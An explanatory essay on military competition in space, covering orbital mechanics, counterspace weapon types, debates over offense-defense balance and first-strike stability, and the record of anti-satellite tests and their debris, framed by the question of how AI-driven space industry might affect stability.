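# Offense and Defense in Space, and Stability Among Powers with Advanced AI

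## Satellites, the weapons that threaten them, and first-strike stability

Military competition in space is mostly a contest over satellites. Armed forces use them to observe, communicate, navigate and detect missile launches, and since the late 1950s several states have worked on weapons that could deny an enemy those services. Analysts have long asked whether this contest favors whoever attacks first, because that advantage could turn a political crisis into a war. A newer question is what would happen if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could build satellites, power stations and factories in orbit much faster than people can. The states that own them might have more to fear from one another, or they might have less to fight over.

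### Orbits

A satellite in a circular orbit has only one possible speed at a given altitude: v = √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, M is Earth's mass and r is the distance from Earth's center. The satellite's own mass does not appear in the formula, so a shoebox-sized satellite and a bus-sized one at the same altitude move equally fast. Higher orbits are slower as well as longer. Reesman and Wilson (2020), two engineers at The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government, give these figures for the main regions:

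| Region | Altitude | Speed | Time for one orbit | Typical military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit (LEO) | 160–2,000 km | 7–8 km/s | 1.5–2 hours | Reconnaissance, large communications fleets |
| Medium Earth orbit | 2,000–35,000 km | 3–7 km/s | 2–23.5 hours | Navigation, including GPS |
| Geosynchronous orbit (GEO) | 35,786 km | 3 km/s | 24 hours | Missile warning, communications |

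For comparison, an average bullet travels at about 0.75 km/s. A GEO satellite above the equator matches Earth's rotation, so it stays over one spot on the ground.

A satellite follows nearly the same path on every orbit unless it fires an engine. Thin air slows satellites below about 600 km, and orbits shift because Earth is not a perfect sphere, but trackers can correct for both effects. Anyone with good radar and telescope data can therefore predict a satellite's position well in advance.

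Leaving that path takes a lot of propellant. Engineers measure a maneuver by its delta-v, the total change of velocity that the engine must supply. Tilting the plane of a circular orbit by an angle θ takes a delta-v of 2v sin(θ/2), where v is the satellite's speed, and v is so large that even small turns require a lot of delta-v. In the physics primer *Maneuvering in Space*, a satellite at 500 km, moving at 7.6 km/s, needs 2 km/s for a 15-degree turn and about 11 km/s for a 90-degree turn. To gain 2 km/s with a conventional engine, a satellite must carry its own mass again in propellant. Climbing from 400 to 1,000 km, by contrast, takes only 0.32 km/s. Turns take less delta-v in GEO, where satellites move more slowly, but they can still use much of a satellite's supply. In 2018 a rocket left a GEO satellite in a plane 17 degrees off, and Reesman and Wilson report that the correction used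 about 40 percent of the satellite's lifetime delta-v.

Refueling would loosen this limit. Reesman and Wilson wrote in 2020 that there was no effective filling station in orbit. In the second half of 2025, two Chinese satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, docked and undocked. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes this as probably the first time one satellite refueled another at that altitude, though China has not commented. The United States is still debating whether constant movement is worth the fuel. In a debate published by The Aerospace Corporation (2024), Thomas Roberts opposed making constant movement a central principle for the US Space Force, partly because he considered it an inefficient way to get the advantages its supporters want.

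These constraints also affect attackers, to a degree that depends on the weapon. A missile from the ground can reach LEO in under ten minutes and GEO in under five hours. An attacking satellite has more difficulty reaching its target. Speeding up lifts it into a higher, slower orbit, so to catch a target ahead of it in the same orbit, it must either drop lower to gain ground or climb and wait for the target to come around. At 500 km, reaching a target on the far side of the same orbit takes at least four hours and a great deal of fuel. In GEO, moving into position takes days or weeks.

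An attacker can complete much of the slow part of an attack in orbit during peacetime, in full view, by matching the target's orbital plane. Its satellite can then sit 100 km away, looking harmless, and needs only a small burn to strike at any time the attacker chooses. Dodging uses fuel and often interrupts the target's work, which may be all the attacker wanted.

### What armed forces get from satellites

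Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket launches. Navigation satellites give troops, ships and guided weapons their positions, communications satellites carry orders and data, and reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground or intercept radio signals. The American KH-11, first launched in 1976, was the first to deliver optical pictures in near real time.

For most of the Cold War, these satellites mainly served nuclear strategy, and both superpowers thought them stabilizing because each could use them to watch the other's arsenal. In a foreword to Harrison, Johnson and colleagues' *Space Threat Assessment 2020* (2020), Martin Faga, a former director of the US agency that runs spy satellites, dates the change to the 1991 Gulf War, when satellites were supporting forces on the battlefield almost instantly. Russian analysts noticed how much the quick American victory depended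 on precision weapons and real-time intelligence, and Russia and China began sustained work on ways to attack the satellites that supported both.

An enemy can attack any of the three parts of a space system: the satellite, its radio links to Earth, and the ground stations. An uplink carries commands to the satellite, and a downlink carries data from it to users. Ground stations send the commands and receive much of the data. Harrison and colleagues point out that ground stations are often easier to attack than anything in orbit. They are visible, many are outside the home country, and an attacker can disable one indirectly by cutting its electricity, water or data lines. Controlling space therefore means keeping one's own services running while reducing the enemy's, and has little to do with holding territory.

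### Five families of counterspace weapon

A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting or destroying satellites, their radio links or their ground stations. One aimed at the satellite itself is an anti-satellite weapon, or ASAT. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026), an annual survey of public information, sorts counterspace weapons into five families. The table combines these families with Harrison and colleagues' ratings of individual weapons.

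| Family | How it works | Reversible? | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-ascent | A missile from Earth hits the satellite without entering orbit | No | Yes, from the launch site | Yes, and it can endanger other satellites |
| Co-orbital | A spacecraft enters orbit and approaches its target to damage, seize or disable it | Depends on the method | Usually, by tracing the attacker's earlier orbit | Sometimes |
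| Electronic | Jamming drowns out a radio signal; spoofing puts a false one in its place | Yes | Sometimes | None |
| Directed-energy | A laser or microwave beam blinds sensors or damages parts | Depends on power and target | A laser aimed at a sensor gives away its location; other beams are hard to trace | None directly, but a dead satellite can drift into others |
| Cyber | Intruders read or corrupt data, or take over the controls | Usually, unless they ruin the satellite | Rarely with confidence | None directly, with the same risk of drift |

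Two kinds of attack do not fit the scheme well. Ordinary bombs and missiles can destroy a ground station, which its owner can rebuild. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites indiscriminately, including the attacker's own, and leave radiation there for months or years.

Reversible attacks, whose effects end when the attacker stops, are the easiest to mistake for accidents. In 2015 General John Hyten, who then led US Air Force Space Command, said the American military was unintentionally jamming its own communications satellites 23 times a month on average. Encryption is only a partial defense against electronic attack, because a spoofer can mislead receivers without breaking the encryption by recording the encrypted military GPS signal and rebroadcasting it with a slight delay.

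The attacker also needs to know whether the attack worked. A missile strike can be confirmed within minutes, but someone who jams an uplink or dazzles a camera gets no such confirmation, and a general can hardly plan an offensive that depends on blinding a satellite that may still be working. A disarming first strike requires more certainty than jamming and dazzling usually provide. Harrison and colleagues conclude that quiet, reversible weapons suit a government that wants to signal resolve or make intervention harder without provoking a larger response.

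The Secure World Foundation counts 13 countries with counterspace programs of some kind. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). So far, states have used only non-destructive counterspace weapons in active wars. Intentions are often hard to infer from hardware. For example, France, Germany, India and Japan have all shown interest in "bodyguard" satellites, but a spacecraft that can approach a friendly satellite to protect it could also approach another country's to attack it.

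### Stability and the offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending, often measured by what each side must spend to offset the other. Conditions are offense-dominant when attacking is cheaper and more effective than defending, and defense-dominant when the reverse is true. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of offense dominance. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general in the US Air Force, spent most of a year comparing every way of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile interceptors to fallout shelters. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the comparison showed that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment at lower cost with a larger attack.

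Kent and David Thaler developed the idea of first-strike stability at RAND, an American research institute. They call a crisis stable when neither leader believes that the rival feels "pressured by the posture of forces to strike first". Posture means which weapons a side has, where it keeps them and how ready they are. If a side keeps a hundred missiles in silos whose coordinates the enemy knows, the enemy is tempted to shoot early and the owner is tempted to fire before losing them. Neither side has that temptation when the owner instead keeps twenty missiles on submarines at sea. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) accordingly found that merely cutting the number of American and Soviet weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it.

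Forrest Morgan, also of RAND, applied the concept to space in 2010. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his study, *Deterrence and First-Strike Stability in Space*, notes that the analogy with nuclear weapons has an obvious weakness, because attacks on satellites largely lack the prospect of catastrophe that restrains nuclear powers. Morgan proposed deterring such attacks both by threatening punishment and by making them less useful to the attacker.

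Arms-race stability, which concerns slower decisions, exists when neither side gains enough from building more weapons to set off a competitive build-up. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a co-orbital ASAT and the US Defense Department warned of a "hunter-killer satellite", but neither side rushed to outbuild the other. According to Gallagher and Sankaran in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, American officials judged the threat limited, made their satellites less vulnerable and kept work on their own weapon to modest research.

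A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by that rival is imminent. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is an example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon at the time. An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes its rival is about to strike.

A domain where attack is easy can still be stable, as Kent's own study shows, although people often conflate the first two concepts and assume otherwise. After the study found that offense dominated, US policy put less weight on limiting damage and more on a secure second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate effectively after absorbing an attack. Destroying a city remained easy but was no longer worth doing, because the other side could always retaliate. Gallagher and Sankaran add that some analysts still worried that a risk-taking adversary might try a limited strike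 and bet that the victim would give way.

The comparison that matters is between striking and waiting. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, insist on this point: a state has a first-mover advantage if it does better by going first than by holding back, whether or not it ends up ahead of its rival. A rough model makes the comparison explicit. Suppose a government believes that, if it waits, its rival will attack its satellites with probability p. Let g be what the government would gain in the wider war by blinding the rival first, c what it would pay for doing so in retaliation and escalation, and s what it would lose if the rival struck first. Striking beats waiting when

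g − c > −ps, or equivalently g + ps > c.

If g = 2, s = 4 and c = 5, the government strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above three in four. If both armies then learn to fight nearly as well without satellites, so that g and s each fall to 1, the left side can never exceed 2, which is less than c. The government then has no reason to strike first, however likely it thinks an attack is, even though the satellites are as easy to destroy as before. The danger in the first case is that p is self-reinforcing, because each government's reasons to strike also give the other reason to expect an attack.

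The values of s and g can differ between the two sides. McClintock and colleagues describe Russia as much less dependent on space than the United States, which gives Russia a small s and a potentially large g. China's dependence is growing, and they expect this to make China more cautious. An attack's immediate success can also be a misleading guide to g. Japan's strike on Pearl Harbor in 1941 achieved what its planners wanted that day, but it also united the United States behind winning the war.

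McClintock and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "first mover". One is being first to use a weapon, which plays out over hours or days, and the other is being first to innovate and invest, which can take decades. AI matters here to the second. Powers with advanced AI, in the sense used here, are states whose AI does much of their research, production and military planning. If such a state began to pull ahead in building industry beyond Earth, its rival might see a reason for preventive attack even when nobody was threatening anyone's satellites. The rival might also find that there was enough sunlight and material for both. We therefore need to ask whether orbit now rewards the side that strikes first, and whether AI-driven industry in space would change that.

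## Theories of whether offense or defense has the advantage in orbit

Most people who write about military space assume that the attacker has the advantage. James Finch and Shawn Steene, who had held senior space-policy posts at the Pentagon, wrote in 2011 that threatening satellites was far easier and cheaper than defending them. The strategist Colin Gray had reached a similar view more tentatively in 1993. Townsend (2020), a US Army space officer, complains in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that people often repeat this claim as fact with little evidence. Townsend thinks it is mostly wrong, but presents the reasoning behind it fairly before answering it.

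### Why attack looks easier

Satellites are fragile, and their enemies can predict their paths. Shielding and spare fuel use up mass that a satellite could otherwise devote to the cameras or antennas it was launched to carry, while an attacker can devote its whole weapon to the attack. A military satellite may take nearly ten years to design and then operates for another 10 to 15 with no realistic way to upgrade it, so a weapon built to attack it will usually be newer. Governments own few such satellites and cannot replace them quickly.

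One argument for an offensive advantage is that satellites have no terrain to hide behind, and even a successful dodge can interrupt their work. On land, a defender in the middle of its own territory can often reinforce a threatened spot faster than the attacker can, but in space both sides have to launch from Earth under the same physical limits. The attacker also chooses when to strike, and a weapon that only has to break a satellite should cost less than the satellite.

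Satellites follow predictable paths and have no terrain for cover because of physics, and more spending won't change that. They have been few and slow to replace because of how governments bought them when launches were expensive. Much of the dispute is about whether attackers keep their advantage once satellites are numerous and cheap.

Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, draws on classical military theory to argue more generally that the defender's advantages on land do not carry over to space. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz held that defense is the stronger form of war on land. A defender fights near its supplies, behind fortifications and often out of sight, while an invader loses strength as it advances until the attack "culminates", meaning that it can go no further. Kleitz, who also draws on the British naval theorist Julian Corbett, argues that space is too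 transparent and too remote to give defenders these benefits, and that the things that wear down an invading army have much less effect there. Kleitz therefore recommends a "parallel offensive", in which a state under attack defends itself by counterattacking immediately.

A state that defends itself by planning to counterattack immediately must keep its weapons ready all the time, and its rival will have trouble telling this apart from preparation for a first strike. Kleitz accepts that an offensive advantage may increase the temptation to strike first, but thinks that deterrence, arms control and the ability to respond outside space can keep that temptation from leading to war.

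In The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* (2016), Edward Ferguson and John Klein interpret Clausewitz as favoring the defender, who gains strength by waiting for an attack in a position prepared beforehand. In orbit, the preparations would include hardened and maneuverable satellites, spare capacity, deception and much better intelligence about the intentions of other spacecraft's operators. They also borrow strategist Everett Dolman's idea that a spacecraft higher in Earth's gravity well has an advantage over a lower one, as troops on a hill do. Klein has since proposed "Guardian Angels", which a review from NDU Press (2025) describes as autonomous spacecraft that would fly close to a satellite to defend it. Klein takes from Corbett the idea of a "fleet in being", a force that avoids a decisive battle until conditions improve.

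Both sides cite the same two theorists for support, so quoting them cannot settle the question. Kleitz has the stronger argument about satellites as they were in 2016, because Ferguson and Klein concede that the systems then in orbit could not exploit the strength of defense. Their claim is about what a well-prepared defender could do.

The belief that offense has the advantage shapes strategic advice. An essay in *Small Wars Journal* uses Corbett and Clausewitz to recommend an offensive posture in orbit, partly because the attacker chooses the time and place. *The Best Defense Is a Good Low Gravity Offense*, a Canadian Forces College paper, goes further and argues that if war breaks out, the Combined Space Operations partnership of the United States and its allies must strike first in space. A rival that reads such advice has another reason to strike first.

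### Townsend's three levels

Townsend starts from the fact that armed forces use satellites to gather and transmit information. A state therefore has to defend the flow of information, and any one satellite may be only one way to maintain it. Townsend counts a defense as successful only if it holds "without significant degradation of capability". Geography matters little, because orbital mechanics are the same for every state. A launch site near the equator helps only modestly. A Soyuz rocket can lift 22 percent more to GEO from French Guiana than from Baikonur. Technology is therefore the main influence on whether offense or defense has the advantage, and it was changing fast. The number of active satellites rose from about 500 in 2008 to 2,218 in December 2019.

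Communications are the easiest service to protect this way. An attacker has to find the right signal among many, and the user can then switch to another frequency, band or satellite within moments. Military users also share commercial satellites with others, so an attack may bring a third country into the war. Imagery is harder to protect because a satellite must have its target in view to photograph it. But in 2018 there were 684 active Earth-observation satellites, almost twice as many as in 2016, and the American company Planet alone was photographing the whole globe daily at a resolution of three to five meters. Missile warning had no commercial substitute.

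Townsend concludes that the balance depends on the level of war. At the tactical level (a single satellite), it strongly favors offense. At the operational level (a constellation), it is roughly neutral and shifts toward defense as satellites become more numerous and easier to replace. At the strategic level (a nation's whole ability to use space), it slightly favors defense, as long as the nation can buy services from a neutral commercial market. Overall, Townsend judged in 2020 that the balance was nearly neutral, tilted slightly toward offense, and expected new LEO constellations to tilt it slightly toward defense over the next decade.

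The strategic level is the least useful of the three for judging first strikes. A government planning an invasion may only need its enemy's targeting to fail for two weeks, rather than to shut the enemy out of space permanently. A country that keeps most of its access to space over a year can still lose its targeting for those two weeks. Relying on commercial backup has another weakness. Townsend acknowledges that companies are unlikely to pay for wartime protection, so the extra satellites are individually easier to attack.

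### The security dilemma in orbit

In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own safety, which makes its neighbors feel less safe, so they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when offense has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If states can tell them apart, a state can protect itself with weapons that threaten nobody.

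Townsend classifies space systems by what they do to other spacecraft. A satellite that gathers or relays information counts as defensive, even if it helps to guide bombs, while a system designed to harm or interfere with satellites counts as offensive. This follows a norm from the 1950s, when the Eisenhower administration quietly promoted a definition of "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" because it wanted to fly reconnaissance satellites. Most systems in orbit are easy to classify by this standard, but missile interceptors are harder because they can also hit satellites in low orbits. Secrecy can also make classification difficult. After Russia launched three military communications satellites in 2014, a piece of supposed launch debris began to maneuver, and outsiders could not tell whether it was an experimental repair vehicle or a weapon.

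Spacecraft that service other satellites are harder to classify. China's SJ-21, one of the two satellites that docked in GEO in 2025, had earlier attached itself to a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it to a disposal orbit. This was useful cleanup, but a spacecraft that can do it might also be able to tow away a working satellite. General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, named SJ-21 alongside lasers and anti-satellite missiles as a capability of concern.

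Even if China intended only to remove junk, the United States could not verify this and might build bodyguard satellites for its own fleet in GEO. China would have the same doubts about those satellites, and so a reason to build more spacecraft like SJ-21. Both countries could respond this way without wanting a fight. Rivals of the United States already have nearly the same worry about the X-37B, an American spaceplane. Gallagher and Sankaran similarly suggest that the most destabilizing effects of new space technology come from how countries react to what they think others might do.

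Townsend sees two limits on the danger from such dual-use spacecraft. A country can justify only as many as it has commercial work for, so a much larger fleet would reveal its military purpose. They would also be poor weapons, as an airliner would be a poor bomber. These limits are more reassuring in LEO than in GEO, where some of the most important military fleets have so few satellites that a handful of tugs might be enough for an attack.

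On Jervis's scheme, there should be no security dilemma when offense has a slight advantage and offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, though aggression would remain possible. Townsend admits that this does not match what governments are doing, and attributes the mismatch to their beliefs that offense dominates and that the weapons cannot be told apart. A later model by Charles Glaser fits better because it adds each side's beliefs about the other's motives. If a state thinks its rival is as likely to be greedy as to be merely seeking security, it faces a severe dilemma when offense has the advantage but only a mild one when defense does. In orbit, a state can hardly disarm toward one rival while deterring another, because its satellites pass near everyone's.

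Townsend therefore recommends robust defenses and spreading each function over many satellites. In *Security and Stability in the New Space Age* (2020), Townsend also studies relying more on commercial satellites to defuse the dilemma, and the practical limits of doing so.

### Goodman's reply and the Space Force's doctrine

Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that the trends favor the attacker. Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "offense-dominant," which Goodman uses to mean that attack is easier than usual, even if defense is still easier than attack. Townsend's nearly neutral balance could count as offense-dominant by that definition.

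Most of Goodman's evidence compares the cost of satellites with the cost of attacking them. The newest GPS satellites cost about $497 million each, so the minimum constellation of 24 would cost about $11.9 billion, while experimenters have jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio. Goodman estimates that jamming at militarily useful distances would take an amplifier costing tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008, the United States spent between $40 million and $60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman conservatively puts the ratio of the attack's cost to the satellite's at one to four.

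These comparisons use the price of the target, but the balance depends on the cost of protecting the service. A jammer blocks GPS in one region while it is switched on, but leaves the $11.9 billion worth of satellites intact. The defender's cost is whatever it spends on better receivers or on finding the jammer. The satellite shot down in 2008 was already out of order and undefended. The same missile would look like a poor bargain against one cheap satellite among thousands. Goodman reasonably responds to this last point that technical constraints prevent the Space Force from moving all of its missions to large fleets of small satellites.

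Goodman also treats the spread of anti-satellite programs as a sign that states agree that offense dominates. Townsend thinks these states are mistaken, and if so, their agreement shows only that many of them share the same mistaken belief.

Goodman's point about mobility is more troubling. American launch prices to LEO fell from $11,600 per kilogram in 2004 to $1,500 by 2018. Cheap, frequent launches help defense by letting a state replace the satellites it loses, but they also let it put weapons into orbit faster, and its rivals cannot know which it intends. Refueling raises the same problem because it also lets weapons maneuver more freely.

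Goodman disagrees with Ferguson and Klein about who benefits from better tracking. They regard knowledge of what is happening in orbit as the foundation of defense because it gives warning of an attack. Goodman argues that it mainly helps attackers, who can aim better and have less reason to fear hidden defenses. Surprise also remains possible, because a tracked satellite may carry an unknown payload. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the defender can act on the warning. An hour's notice helps a satellite with enough fuel to dodge, or an operator that can reroute its traffic, more than it helps a large satellite with an almost empty tank.

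Goodman applies this to "competitive endurance", the Space Force's theory of how to succeed without a war, which General Chance Saltzman set out in 2023. Its tenets are to avoid operational surprise, deny an enemy any advantage from moving first, and conduct counterspace operations responsibly. It aims to achieve space superiority when necessary while keeping space safe, stable and usable in the long term. Goodman argues that these aims conflict. The forces needed for superiority will alarm rivals, who cannot be sure of American intentions. The signals most likely to reassure them, such as disarmament, would leave the United States without those forces and exposed if others did not follow.

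Goodman's remedies are fairly close to Townsend's. Goodman says the Space Force should prefer weapons with short range and little mobility, which are better suited to guarding than to attacking. It should also publish a doctrine on protection and declassify more about its defenses. Although the two officers disagree about the offense-defense balance, both want the United States to buy and publicize defenses, which suggests that this policy does not depend on settling their argument.

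### Hegemony, restraint and politics on Earth

Everett Dolman's theory, which he calls *Astropolitik*, treats weapons and warfare in orbit as inevitable. Dolman expects states to compete to command space unless one of them is strong enough to keep order, and he wants the United States to be that benevolent hegemon. But if a hegemon relied on huge fleets in orbit and its rivals had almost nothing there, the rivals would have little to lose from making orbit unusable.

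James Clay Moltz draws the opposite lesson from history. Forecasts of unrestrained competition in space have repeatedly failed, because the space powers recognized that they depended on the same environment and held back. Moltz also expects networks of many small, commercially led satellites to be less vulnerable than the old military fleets. The historical record supports his view, but it is weaker evidence of how a state that barely uses space would behave, because much of it comes from a period when two superpowers dominated space and both wanted their satellites to watch each other's missiles.

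Bleddyn Bowen argues that war in space is a continuation of politics on Earth. It follows that nobody can infer the chance of a first strike from the hardware. In the rough model introduced earlier, a government strikes when g + ps > c. The probability p of being attacked depends mostly on political disputes on Earth. So does much of g, the gain from blinding the rival, because blinding a rival is worth little unless there is a military campaign to win.

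### Four factors behind a first strike

Forrest Morgan argued in a 2010 study that first-strike stability in space seemed to be eroding. A later RAND report builds on that study, and scholars who have since extended his work look at four factors.

Redundancy and resilience come first because they determine whether an attack would achieve anything. Spare satellites, hardening, engines for evasion, rapid replacement and dispersed ground terminals all help. The value of the target also matters, and it varies by orbit. Small fleets in GEO support nuclear command and missile warning, and having a thousand communications satellites in LEO does not protect those fleets. A third factor is how likely the available weapons are to escalate the conflict. Reversible jamming is much less likely to do so than a missile strike. The last factor is political context. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China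 would depend on space less than the United States would because it would be fighting near its own coast, with more ground-based alternatives to satellites.

These factors can conflict. America's main infrared missile-warning fleet is a tempting target because it has only about ten satellites, but attacking it is dangerous because the attack could look like the start of a nuclear war. Redundancy can also backfire. If limited attacks cannot disable a large constellation, an enemy may give up, or it may look for a more drastic weapon. Giving up is more likely under symmetry of dependence, when losing their satellites would hurt both rivals about equally, because a state with little in orbit has less reason for restraint.

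### Putting stability into a number

Glenn Kent and David Thaler tried to measure this kind of temptation for nuclear forces. Deterrence, as American analysts usually calculated it, compared the cost of starting a war with the cost of peace. Kent preferred the comparison between striking and waiting, and in the memoir that RAND published in 2008 he defined an index of first-strike stability for two rivals, A and B:

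index = (A's cost if it strikes first ÷ A's cost if it is struck first) × (B's cost if it strikes first ÷ B's cost if it is struck first)

The result ranges from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that going first makes no difference to either side, while a value near 0 means that at least one side can avoid most of its losses by going first.

If two countries each rely on a few large satellites, a country might lose 2 units of what it values if it strikes first and 8 if it is struck first. Dividing the first loss by the second gives each country a ratio of 0.25, and the index is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06, which is very unstable. If both countries spread their services over many satellites, the victim of a first strike can still hit back hard, so the attacker might lose 4.5 and the victim 5. Each ratio is then 0.9, and the index rises to 0.81. The war is about as bad as before, with combined losses of 9.5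 instead of 10, but neither side gains much by starting it.

Kent's measure of cost was slightly more complicated. He took the share of a country's "value" (such as its population and industry) that the war destroyed, and added 0.3 times the share of the rival's value that survived, because he assumed that leaders care more about protecting their own country than about harming the enemy. If a first striker loses 20 percent and destroys 80 percent, its cost is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the victim's is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. The ratio of the first striker's cost to the victim's is again 0.25.

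The index can also show why defenses do not always calm a crisis. In one of Kent's illustrations, each superpower could intercept 3,800 warheads. A Soviet first strike would leave the United States with 3,800 to fire back, and Soviet defenses could stop them all. If the United States fired its full 5,000 first, 1,200 would get through. Defenses that work only against a weakened enemy therefore give a country a reason to strike first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide missile defenses would generally erode first-strike stability when they competed with the other side's missiles. The same could happen in orbit if a country's protected satellites could survive a disorganized retaliation but not a well-planned attack.

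Kent used the index mainly to compare one set of forces with another and attached little meaning to its absolute value. He left out stress, bad information and misread intentions, which can all push a crisis toward war, because he did not think anyone could quantify them. Chrzanowski (1991) warned in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* that models of this type address "only a rather narrow class" of stability questions.

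Some other omissions matter more for satellites. The index doesn't include the probability of being attacked, so it has the same value for close allies as for enemies on the brink of war. It also doesn't account for scale. Losses of 0.02 and 0.08 give the same index as losses of 2 and 8, although a difference of 0.06 is too small to start a war over. Multiplying the two sides' ratios also obscures which side has an incentive to strike first. The index is 0.25 if each side's ratio is 0.5, but also if one side's ratio is 0.25 and the other's is 1, when only one side gains by going first. This is roughly the situation when one country depends on space much less than its rival does.

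Kent could fill in the formula because he had counts of missile silos and warheads, and could estimate that a Soviet warhead had a 70 percent chance of destroying a silo. Nobody has equally good figures for how many satellites an attacker could disable in a day, how quickly the owner could restore service, or how badly an army would fight in the meantime. Kleitz, Townsend and Goodman identify quantities that matter but don't establish how large they are, and the answer can depend on their size. If the attacker loses 4.5 units and the victim loses somewhere between 5 and 8, the index could be anywhere from 0.81 down to 0.32. To narrow that range, analysts need evidence about what weapons do to satellites and how well militaries cope without satellites.

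## What anti-satellite tests have shown

Governments have tested weapons against satellites since 1959, and these tests are the most direct evidence of what such weapons can do. The early American weapons only had to get near a satellite, because a nuclear warhead could destroy it from several kilometers away. In October 1959, an aircraft launched a Bold Orion ballistic missile that passed within 6.4 km of the satellite Explorer VI, which would have been close enough. According to the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), a later weapon, Program 437, put a 1.4-megaton warhead on a Thor rocket that could reach satellites as high as 1,300 km. The warhead would probably have destroyed anything within 8 km. The United States tested the system ten times between 1964 and 1970, using old rocket stages and other debris as targets, and the missile passed within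 8 km of the target nine times. The weapon stayed operational on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific until the early 1970s.

The Soviet Union built a weapon that had to get much closer. Its IS interceptor (short for "satellite fighter") went into orbit, changed course several times to pass near the target, and then exploded, throwing shrapnel that was effective to about 50 meters. In 1968 two interceptors attacked the same satellite, Cosmos 248, twelve days apart, leaving 252 tracked fragments. Testing continued until 1982 at altitudes between 230 and 1,000 km, and left nearly 900 pieces of debris larger than 10 cm. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) lists nine attacks between May 1977 and June 1982, of which six failed, two succeeded and one may have succeeded. Soviet crews had been launching these interceptors since 1967 and they were still unreliable,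 although modern guidance is much better.

The United States then built an anti-satellite missile without a warhead, the ASM-135. An F-15 fighter released it in a steep supersonic climb, and its interceptor homed in on the target's heat and destroyed the target by collision. On September 13, 1985, an ASM-135 destroyed the American satellite Solwind at 555 km. Three of the other four flight tests used stars as targets, which tested the heat-seeking sensor without creating debris. The Air Force wanted 112 missiles and 20 modified fighters, but it got only 15 missiles before the Reagan administration canceled the program in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons.

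A year after the Solwind test, missile defense researchers put two spacecraft into the same orbit at 220 km, let them drift 200 km apart, and then steered them into each other at nearly 3 km/s. The Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Co-orbital Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) describes this as the only co-orbital intercept the United States has conducted.

### The four satellites destroyed since 2007

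For two decades, no state destroyed another satellite in a test. China then launched its SC-19 missile without a known target in 2005, flew one past a satellite in 2006, and destroyed Fengyun-1C, its own aging weather satellite, on January 11, 2007. In February 2008, an American cruiser used an SM-3, a missile-defense interceptor, to destroy USA 193, a failing reconnaissance satellite. India's first attempt failed 30 seconds after launch in February 2019, but its second destroyed Microsat-R, a military imaging satellite, the next month. Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead military satellite, on November 15, 2021, after ten known or suspected test launches of its Nudol missile, at least two of which failed.

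| Date | Tester | Target | Altitude | Tracked debris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1982 | Soviet Union | Several Cosmos satellites | 230–1,000 km | Nearly 900 pieces |
| September 1985 | United States | Solwind | 555 km | 285 pieces |
| September 1986 | United States | Delta rocket stage | 220 km | 16 pieces, all down within two months |
| January 2007 | China | Fengyun-1C | 865 km | About 3,530 pieces, likely to stay up for decades |
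| February 2008 | United States | USA 193 | About 250 km | 174 pieces |
| March 2019 | India | Microsat-R | 283 km | 130 pieces, the last of which took over three years to fall |
| November 2021 | Russia | Cosmos 1408 | About 470 km | Over 1,800 pieces, about 67 of them still up in February 2024 |

In April 2026, the Secure World Foundation counted 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from these four countries' tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. China's 2007 test produced just over half of the total. The foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* listed 6,851 pieces, with 2,920 still in orbit, so the number in orbit fell by about 5 percent in a year.

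### Why altitude decides how long debris lasts

The Chinese and Indian tests are close to a controlled comparison, because their targets weighed almost the same. Fengyun-1C had a mass of 750 kg (WordDisk, *2007 Chinese anti satellite missile test*) and Microsat-R 740 kg (Thiele and Boley, 2021, *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations*). China struck its satellite about 580 km higher than India did.

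Air resistance slows a fragment at a rate of

a = ½ ρ C (A/M) v²

where ρ is the density of the air, C is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A/M is the fragment's area divided by its mass, and v is its speed. Light, flat pieces therefore fall sooner than dense ones. Speed varies little across low orbits, but air density falls steeply with height, so debris at 865 km loses energy far more slowly than debris at 283 km.

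A collision also throws fragments into new orbits, some of them much higher than the satellite's, but each new orbit still passes close to the point of collision. A piece of Microsat-R that flew up to 1,500 km would come back down to about 283 km on every orbit, where the air would slow it a little and lower the top of its path. Tracking data from Marco Langbroek, reported in Main Engine Cut Off's *Mission Shakti, 9 Months Later* (2019), fit this explanation. After nine months, 18 of 125 well-tracked Indian fragments were still up. Nine of them climbed above 1,000 km, and one reached 1,760 km, but the lowest point of every orbit was below about 280 km.

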